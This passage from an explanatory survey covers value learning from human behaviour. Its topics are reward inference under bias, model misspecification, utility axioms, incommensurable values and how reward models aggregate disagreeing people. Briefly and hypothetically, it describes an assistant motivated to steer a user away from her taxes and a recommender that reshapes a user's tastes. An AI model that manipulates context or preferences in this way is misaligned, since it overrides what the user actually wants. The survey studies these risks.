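Suppose the shortest program for Maria's policy is a million characters long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any fitting pair into one for the policy. If that instruction takes 100 characters, no program for a fitting pair can be more than 100 characters shorter than the policy's shortest program. But a few short instructions also turn the policy's program into one for any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum length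 and a preference for simplicity favours them.

Preferring simple explanations also fails to separate Maria's true values from their opposite. If (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does the pair in which every reward has its sign reversed and the planner reverses the signs back before planning. Describing the reversed pair takes only a few extra characters, so simplicity gives the learner almost no reason to conclude that Maria is trying, with some lapses, to get what she wants rather than to avoid it.

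The last step is to show that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A reasonable pair has to contain information that isn't in Maria's policy. It has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair also reflects the views of whoever is judging. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. In a third, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

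Even if this step is wrong and the reasonable pair is the shortest of all, a preference for simplicity would still not be enough to identify it, because the reversed pair would be nearly as short.

Another objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, and restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, so the claim is less definite than an ordinary theorem. But the objection doesn't help anyone build a learner, because they would already have to know Maria's values to design the special language.

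The most obvious objection is that people infer what others want from their mistakes all the time. If Maria runs for the bus and misses it, everyone at the stop knows that she wanted to catch it, and nobody thinks that she wanted to miss it and chose a poor way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such judgements often agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

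### Normative assumptions

A normative assumption is a claim about a person's reward function or planner that no observation of behaviour could establish, and that lets a learner choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. One example is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Boltzmann rationality is a much stronger normative assumption, so every method in the earlier sections already relied on one.

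A learner that asks Maria about her mistakes still has to assume that her regrets are better evidence of her values than her ride along the main road was. Her saying "I wish I had taken the canal" is also behaviour, and it would fit a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she means. The assumption is often sensible, but not always, because people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

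A researcher can make the assumption specific by listing the errors a person might make. Evans and colleagues did this with simulated walkers looking for lunch. One of them, Alice, heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A preference for the café doesn't explain why she went in, and a preference for doughnuts doesn't explain why she didn't go to another branch of the shop that was closer to her starting point. But she may discount hyperbolically and be "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee how tempting the shop will be up close. Another walker, Beth, is "sophisticated". She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid it. The learning algorithm calculates how probable many different combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given the route.

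In another test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, but far fewer would have agreed if people had simply counted visits. When people explained Alice's and Beth's routes in their own words, without knowing what either walker believed, their three most common kinds of explanation matched the model's three most probable ones. These experiments show that some of the model's normative assumptions match people's. They can't show that those assumptions are correct, because the walkers were drawings and had no real preferences to check against.

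*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a 2021 finding by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan that a learner that knows which kind of irrationality a person has can infer rewards better than it could from someone who acts optimally. Alice's route suggests why. If an optimal walker goes to the café, we learn that she values it more than the doughnuts, but not by how much. Alice set out for the café but gave in to the doughnuts on the way, so we learn that she values the café more, but not very much more.

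### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner as well as the rewards. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks and can use them to learn how the person plans. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it.

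They tested both versions in small mazes on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners that were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards averaged 89.5 per cent, and starting from near-optimality averaged 86.4. The same kind of network averaged 79.7 per cent under an assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 under an assumption of perfect optimality.

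However, the network is only an approximate planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the result from about 87 per cent to 98.1. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. Their full results are more mixed. The exact calculation also did well, at 87.5 per cent or better, with demonstrators who were biased but had no random noise. But it collected only 8.7 per cent with a demonstrator who had Boltzmann noise and no other bias, and it averaged 71.9 per cent across all 12 demonstrators, well below the learned planners.

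One version dropped the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal and trained the network and the rewards together from a random start. Its inferred rewards were worth 2.6 per cent of the maximum, yet it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in mazes with the same rewards and different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of moves, against 64 per cent for the version that started near optimality and 26 per cent for the exact calculation that had recovered the rewards almost perfectly. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the network and the rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards alone were almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

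### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that a person's way of choosing does not change. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers. A learner that counts every early choice as evidence of taste will overrate the genres the person tried and disliked.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a predictor that is given such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoys them. They first assume only that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. A simple predictor that recommends the person's latest choice then works. Over any number of choices, its total regret is at most the person's own regret plus 1. If the person faces several situations, the predictor recommends the latest choice made in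 each, and the extra regret is at most the number of situations.

But no method can reliably estimate the sizes of the rewards, because for any method there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error never shrinks to zero. For example, a person who has settled on thrillers may watch the same films whether they find comedies slightly less enjoyable or unbearable.

The predictor can recover the sizes under a stronger assumption, which is that the person always chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually approach the true ones. The predictor can then pick the rewards whose Boltzmann probabilities match the frequencies of the person's choices so far, and its average error shrinks to zero. It must know β and the sum of all the rewards, which fixes the arbitrary constant. The person must also keep making mistakes forever, because the mistakes reveal the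 gaps between rewards.

### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No model of Maria will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred values.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use two functions to describe the problem. The learner assumes that a person with rewards R behaves according to f(R), but the person actually behaves according to g(R). With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward function whose behaviour under f matches the person's actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every reward function the learner might find this way is within a distance ε of the true one. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are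 unrelated. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can account for any behaviour that g produces, and that the learner would come within ε if f were correct.

In their 2023 paper, they required an exact match instead of a small distance, and the results favour Boltzmann rationality over the alternatives. If the learner assumes perfect optimality, its model of the person must be exactly right. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies as long as, in every state, the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best action more often than any worse one. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. But to rank all policies correctly, and not only find the best, the learner must be right about everything except β. An error in β multiplies all the values by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged.

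The smoker and the walker who usually ends up with doughnuts fail even the easier condition, because they take the worse action more often.

The results can be worse when the learner assumes the wrong discount rate. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the error, the inferred rewards can be at least as far from the true ones as an unrelated reward function would be. In 2023 they had presumed that a small error would do little harm.

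In the ferry example, Maria's true rewards are −1 for the ferry, −1 for the walk from the harbour and −3 for the bus. She discounts the second step by 0.95, so the ferry and the walk are worth −1.95 together, about 1 better than the bus. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.9. Rewards of about 88 for the ferry, −100 for the walk and −3 for the bus then fit her choices perfectly, because 88 − 0.9 × 100 is about −2. But at her real discount, these rewards make the ferry and the walk worth about −7, so a program that used them would recommend the bus. Even if the learner had assumed 0.949, a reward of −2,000 for the walk could lead to the same wrong recommendation.

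An error about the outcomes of actions is equally dangerous if rewards can depend on those outcomes. Rewards that fit Maria's choices for one probability of finding a bicycle can give a quite different average for another, as with the second bicycle rack in the last section.

Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to every small change in behaviour. If Maria barely cares which route she takes, she might choose the canal on 51 evenings out of 100. If she chose it on 49 instead, the learner would infer the opposite preference. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward function can be large and still barely affect behaviour if most of its size comes from potential shaping.

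These are worst cases. A single reward function that misleads the learner is enough to break the guarantee, even if the learner would do well for nearly all others. Most people would find a reward of −2,000 for a walk from the harbour implausible, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of the failures. It is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

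Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion under more favourable conditions. They first prove a negative result of their own. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of recorded actions one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose rewards are very different from the inferred ones. However, this person has to depart from the model at precisely the actions that the learner happened to record, which is unlikely outside a proof. They then show that, under two conditions,

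average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's choices and the model's

where the divergence is again Kullback-Leibler. One condition is that the data would single out the true rewards if the model were correct. The other is strong log-concavity, which means roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the data falls as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values.

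The bound can be loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If the learner has to allow for gaps between the options so large that p is 99 per cent, 2/c is at least 200. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for a person with false beliefs about the effects of actions. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, the divergence is at most 400 times the largest error in the person's beliefs. These bounds show that better models of people lead to better estimates of their values, but current models may still not be good enough.

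The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate construct their failures from rewards that the data can't distinguish, and Hong and colleagues' first condition assumes that there are none. A small error in the model may well do little harm if the learner is estimating a few numbers that the data would determine under a correct model, but there is no such assurance if it is searching among all possible reward functions.

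The experiments by Hong and colleagues belong to the easier case. In one, 10 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their flights. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they flew near-optimally misplaced the pad. The researchers then trained a model on the players' flights and mixed it with the near-optimal model in different proportions. The error shrank steadily as the share of the human model grew. But the pad's position is a single number, and the mixtures moved straight towards the players' real behaviour. Someone improving a model of Maria couldn't count on such direct progress. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone who relied on their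 bound in such a case could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

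## Whether one number can stand for a person's values

The earlier sections describe how to find Maria's value function, on the assumption that she has one. Fitting a model always produces numbers, so a learning algorithm will return a value function even if none fits her preferences.

### What must hold for the numbers to exist

Ranking finitely many options requires only that a person's preferences be complete and transitive. A cardinal scale, on which the average value of a gamble measures how good the gamble is, also requires continuity and independence, the other two von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

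Continuity means that if Maria ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above walking, then she values some gamble between cycling and walking exactly as much as the bus. For her, that gamble gave a 3/4 chance of cycling. Someone who wants a shorter journey but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get it violates this axiom.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which of them is better. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that many people violate it. They offered 95 people an imaginary choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent of them took the certain amount. The same people then chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent took the chance of 4,000. The second pair is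 just the first pair with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each option. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the two majority choices require

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

and the second line says that u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000). Anyone who makes both choices can still rank all four gambles, so an ordinal utility function exists for them, but no cardinal one does.

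One defence of the axioms is that they describe considered preferences. When the economist Maurice Allais put such a problem to the statistician Leonard Savage, Savage made a similar pair of choices, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. But not everyone changes their mind, and a learner given only the choices would need a normative assumption to determine which one to discount.

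### Checking a record of purchases

In practice a learner sees a limited list of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to check whether any utility function fits a finite list of purchases. Suppose Maria spends £10 a month on bus and ferry rides, and consider two possible records of what she bought.

| | Bus fare | Ferry fare | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | £1 | £2 | 6 bus, 2 ferry | 2 bus, 4 ferry |
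| June | £2 | £1 | 4 bus, 2 ferry | 4 bus, 2 ferry |

In record 1, her June rides would have cost only £8 at May's fares. She could have bought them in May with money to spare, so she must like her May rides better. The May rides would have cost £14 at June's fares, which explains why she didn't buy them again, so the record passes. In record 2, the June rides would again have cost £8 at May's fares, but the May rides would also have cost £8 at June's fares. She would have to like each set better than the other, so the record fails.

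With more purchases, the condition rules out longer cycles of the same kind. A cycle is a chain in which Maria could have afforded the next purchase each time she made the present one, and which leads back to the start, with at least one step where the next purchase was strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that if there is no such cycle, some utility function that increases with the number of rides fits every purchase. To find one, a computer looks for a number U for each purchase and a positive number λ, the value of an extra pound at the time, such that for every pair

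U(other) ≤ U(bought) + λ × (what the other would have cost − what she spent)

For record 1, this gives U(June) ≤ U(May) − 2λ(May) and U(May) ≤ U(June) + 4λ(June). Both inequalities hold if U(May) = 3, U(June) = 0 and both λ's are 1. For record 2, both differences are −2, so with positive λ's each month's U would have to be lower than the other's, which is impossible.

A pass is weak evidence. With the same λ's, any gap between 2 and 4 would also fit record 1, and a record passes automatically if Maria could never have afforded one month's purchase in another month. A failure is also open to interpretation, since she may have liked the ferry more in May than in June. If the function can depend on the month as well as the rides, every record with one purchase a month passes, including record 2.

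### Options that nobody can rank

Philosophers dispute completeness more than any other axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that neither is better. Philosophers call the values behind such a choice incommensurable.

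A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference. If they valued the two countries exactly equally, an extra £100 a year in one of them would decide the choice, as it would between two identical jobs, but for most people facing this choice it would not. A single function has to give the two countries either equal or unequal numbers, so it cannot represent a person with such a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that find these gaps in real people.

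A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry model would probably fail to detect the gap. If people choose each country half the time, the fitted values are equal, just as they would be for two brands of salt. One could model the gap as an unusually large random disturbance for this pair, which would explain why £100 makes no difference. That might predict choices well, but it would treat a hard decision as a noisy one. A program that acted on the fitted values could then push the person toward either country for a trivial advantage.

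Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in people's preferences make them exploitable. Suppose someone has a place in the democratic country with the extra £100. They have no preference between that and the secure country, so they agree to swap. They also have no preference between the secure country and the democratic one without the £100, so they swap again and end up £100 a year worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that a person should never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. Somebody who follows this rule refuses the second swap. Under the rule, whether they should accept an offer depends on what they gave up earlier, and some decision theorists object that a rational choice should depend only on what is still possible. Still, gaps need not lead to losses, so the risk of exploitation is not a reason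 for a learner to fill them in.

### Preferences made while answering

Even when people do rank two options, the ranking can depend on how someone asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets like these:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

Many people offered a safer bet and a riskier one, each worth about $3.85 on average, choose the safer bet but ask for more money to part with the riskier one. In a 1971 experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these reversals came from careless experiments with too little money at stake. They repeated the experiment in 1979 with better controls, but the reversals persisted.

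When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the possible causes of such reversals in 1990, they attributed only about a tenth of them to intransitive preferences, the cycles described in the section on comparisons. Mostly, people had put too high a price on the long shot. This is probably because a question about price draws attention to the amount one could win, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning it. On this view, people construct a preference when they need one, from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than reporting a stored value. A learner would then recommend the safer bet if it was trained on choices and the long shot if it was trained on prices.

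In experiments that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu published in 1990, however, most people became consistent after a few rounds in which a trader exploited their reversals by buying and selling them bets at their own stated prices. But people can become consistent without discovering a value they already had. In the experiment with social security numbers from the last section, nearly everyone still offered more for the better bottle of wine than for the worse one, even though their prices were partly arbitrary. This suggests that a learner should rely more on how someone ranks options than on the amounts they state.

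### Context and change

Values also vary with the situation. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, a perspective article by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, distinguishes variation in what people mean by a value, in what it takes to live up to it, and in how it ranks against other values. For instance, a lender who wants to protect the worst-off should worry most about approving loans that people can't repay, whereas a hospital with the same aim should worry most about missed diagnoses.

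The natural fix is to include the context in the description of each option, as we did for the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on the day. This works for prediction, but it can go wrong when a system acts on the result. Suppose an assistant typically earns a reward of 5 for answering a weather question and 2 for helping with a tax return. If it maximises its total reward over the week, it has a reason to steer Maria away from her taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate the context. They suggest building systems that compare outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts and have no preference between sequences, but they say it is still unclear how to do this at scale.

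Preferences also change over time. Some changes are easy to accommodate. If Maria stops taking the ferry because she has learned that it is unsafe, a learner can estimate what she would prefer if she knew the facts. Changes are harder to accommodate when neither the old preference nor the new one is a mistake. People's tastes drift, they adapt to what is available, and they sometimes set out to change what they value, for example by practising an art until they can appreciate it.

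The hardest changes to handle are those the system itself causes. Suppose Maria rates documentaries 6 and quiz shows 4, but after a month of quiz shows she would rate quiz shows 9 and documentaries 3. A recommender that maximises her ratings over the year will show her quiz shows until her tastes change. She is then worse off by her original ratings (4 instead of 6) but better off by her later ones (9 instead of 3). More data about her ratings wouldn't determine which set the recommender should use. One could average over her past, present and future selves, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

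Economists have tried to repair preferences by excluding choices people make under conditions such as addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of bias. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences don't determine what counts as addiction or as full information. Whoever does the repair has to make another normative assumption, about what is good for people.

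### Reasons behind preferences

Suppose Maria and a colleague both prefer cycling to taking the bus, Maria for the exercise and her colleague because it is free. Their choices have always matched, but when the city makes buses free, the colleague switches and Maria doesn't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a person's values include more than their preferences. A preference is an ordering of options, and people form it by applying richer concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, that both describe and evaluate things. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Maria first evaluates each journey under each concept that matters to her. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some pairs unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting preferences. A learner that models only the last stage has no basis for predicting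 what she will do when her reasons no longer support the same journey.

Someone who prefers a single function can reply that exercise and cost are features. If the function is a weighted sum of the two, Maria and her colleague have different weights, and choices in which exercise and cost vary separately would reveal them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that this reply has considerable merit, but they point out that many concepts are not features that anyone can measure directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do. This is a good objection to short lists of hand-picked features, but a weaker one to a large neural network, which might learn to compute helpfulness and still output one number.

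They also object that a function does not record why a person makes a trade-off. Two people with identical functions may give different reasons for the same trade-off, so an argument that changes one person's mind may not change the other's. Those reasons matter little for predicting tomorrow's journey, but they matter a good deal when a system has to distinguish a change of mind from manipulation.

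A broader defence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute to David Silver and others, holds that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising a reward. But if Maria promised to be home by six, a reward function can represent her wish to keep the promise only if the state records it. A utility function over whole histories avoids this limitation. However, as in the last section, a function that rewards whatever Maria did fits any behaviour, so the most general version of the claim predicts nothing. Restricted versions, such as a weighted sum of minutes and fares, make predictions that can be false.

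Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept restricted scalar functions as approximations in narrow settings where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving homework problems. They object to what Christiano called ambitious value learning. One number per option is probably good enough for a system that plans Maria's route home, but probably not for one that advises her on whether to emigrate.

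### A score for each value

One alternative is to score each value separately before combining the scores. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values and learn a scoring function for each. They then learn how much weight each person gives to each value. They assume that everyone shares the scoring functions and that only the weights differ.

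In their example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability. Costs count as negative scores.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, yet takes the motorway, the less efficient route, because it is so much better for sustainability. The weights depend on the units, so "twice as important" has no meaning until the scales are fixed. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the same driver would have equal weights.

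The learning has two stages. First, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and say how much better one is, and a network fits a score to these comparisons. Asking about each named value provides information that Drago and colleagues lacked when they tried to recover several objectives from overall verdicts. Second, the learner observes a person's behavior and fits the weights using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

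Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. In a firefighting task, the agents weighed professionalism against getting close enough to the fire to save lives. The method recovered their weights to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99 per cent of their preferences between random courses of action. On a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, it reproduced every agent's choice of routes but not always the weights. For an agent with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also save fuel there, so the method couldn't determine from the routes alone which of the two the agent cared about. Its predictions of that agent's preferences between random pairs of routes were still 95 per cent accurate, but they could be much worse for electric cars, because the link between speed and fuel doesn't hold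 for them.

These tests favoured the method because the researchers built the agents to maximise a weighted sum and, in the second stage, gave the learner each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its journeys. The tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show whether people's values are weighted sums. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real sequences of decisions.

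A follow-up paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that learns one set of weights for each group of similar agents. In its experiments, high agreement with the agents' preferences did not guarantee good policies. In a society of 15 simulated firefighters, a version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons agreed with 91.5 per cent of the agents' preferences, but policies trained on its scores were useless. When the learner could also query preferences about behaviour its own policies produced, agreement rose to 96.8 per cent and the policies came close to the best possible ones. With 28 simulated drivers and three values, agreement was 90.8 per cent.

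Both methods still end with one number per option, so neither can represent the choice between the two countries as a gap. A system that kept the scores separate instead of weighting and combining them could represent that gap. It could report that one country is better for freedom and the other for security, and leave the decision to the person.

### Asking which value is wiser

The other alternative is to ask people about their values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend wants it to be open and intimate. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

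Their method, moral graph elicitation, has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult question. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about real choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It summarises the answers on a "values card".
2. A language model writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.
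3. If a majority agrees, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a child who refuses to do homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. When participants saw their own value next to one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, 89 per cent called its position fair.

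The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, most of which have no arrow, so the small number of cycles is less impressive than it seems. A bigger concern is that participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help measure this effect.

Participants were as likely to endorse a value from a different question (38.3 per cent of the time) as one from the question they had chosen (38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But it could also mean that the cards are too broad to distinguish one situation from another, which would be a problem for a method that relies on values being specific to their context.

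The moral graph preserves some of what a single function loses. It records what people attend to and in which context, and it can leave two values unranked. It also treats some changes of value as improvements, which a fixed function cannot do. But to choose which value a system should follow, Klingefjord and colleagues score the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on it would behave better. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the moral graph study, still described this family of methods as mostly theoretical.

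## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on the answers of hundreds or thousands of people, as if a single person had given them all. If these people want the same things and their answers differ only by random error, pooling the answers gives a better estimate of what they want. If they want different things, the model's scores may not match anyone's values, or even the average of everyone's.

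### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose a bus company asks 100 people on Maria's route to choose between an express bus and one that stops everywhere. Eighty of them value the express 1 more than the stopping bus, so each chooses it 73 per cent of the time. The other 20 live near stops that the express would skip. They value the stopping bus 6 more, so they choose the express only 0.2 per cent of the time. The overall share for the express is

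0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.585

and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.585/0.415), or 0.34, in favour of the express. But the average of the true gaps is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, which favours the stopping bus. If the 20 valued the stopping bus 60 more instead of 6, the average would fall to −11.2 and the fitted gap would still be 0.34, because they already choose the stopping bus almost every time. The same 0.34 would also result if all 100 people slightly preferred the express.

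Averaging people's values assumes that a value of 1 means the same for everyone. Choices alone can't establish this, since the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. Here the unit depends on the noise in each person's choices, so a gap of 1 between two options means that the person chooses the one they value more 73 per cent of the time. Someone who answers carelessly therefore appears to have weak preferences.

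### Why the fitted scores follow a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model, such as where each passenger lives. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to answers affected by hidden context rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against each of the others. With ranked ballots, this gives the same order as awarding an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

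The reason is that, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins must equal its observed wins:

sum over b of σ(v(a) − v(b)) = sum over b of the share who prefer a to b

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the options that win most often overall get the highest scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for every option.

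Suppose that on another route the company also considers a minibus. Sixty passengers rank the express first, the stopping bus second and the minibus last. The other 40 rank the stopping bus first, the minibus second and the express last. Everyone answers without error.

| Service | Against the express | Against the stopping bus | Against the minibus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
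| Stopping bus | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Minibus | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted score of the stopping bus is about 0.3 higher than that of the express, although most passengers prefer the express. If the company left the minibus out of the survey, the express would win. The express would also win if the 60 who prefer it falsely ranked the stopping bus last, because the stopping bus's average would fall to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose answers train a chatbot have the same incentive to misreport.

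They also show that the Borda order matches the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every option. This fails when one option matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The fitted model learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money. They prove that even unlimited comparisons with hidden context do not always determine which option has the highest average value, so no other way of fitting the same data can fully solve this problem. However, giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard if the people who hold them want something dangerous.

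### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Voting theorists judge a voting rule by whether it meets certain conditions, called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the model to score A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

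The minibus example already violates the second condition, because the majority prefers the express to the stopping bus and both to the minibus. Borda count always satisfies the first. But reward models compute scores from features rather than giving each option a separate score. Ge and colleagues prove that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions, even with everyone's complete ranking.

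For example, suppose two thirds of passengers value a bus at its speed plus its comfort, while the rest get travel-sick and care only that it is slow. They compare four buses:

| Bus | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.012 |

Everyone prefers D to C, since it is worth 0.002 more to the majority and 0.01 more to the others. But if passengers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for speed and 0.22 for comfort, and D scores slightly lower than C. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the differences in those pairs are much larger, so they largely determine the weights. Ranking C and D wrongly barely worsens the fit. Choosing C over D loses little value, but the same weights would also reject a bus that is slower by 1 and more comfortable by 1.2, which everyone would prefer.

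*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible models don't remove the problem. Unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with limits on its weights. For weighted sums, unanimity holds under idealised conditions, in which the differences between compared options are equally long and point evenly in all directions, but majority consistency can still fail. This suggests that developers could reduce unanimity failures by choosing which pairs to ask about.

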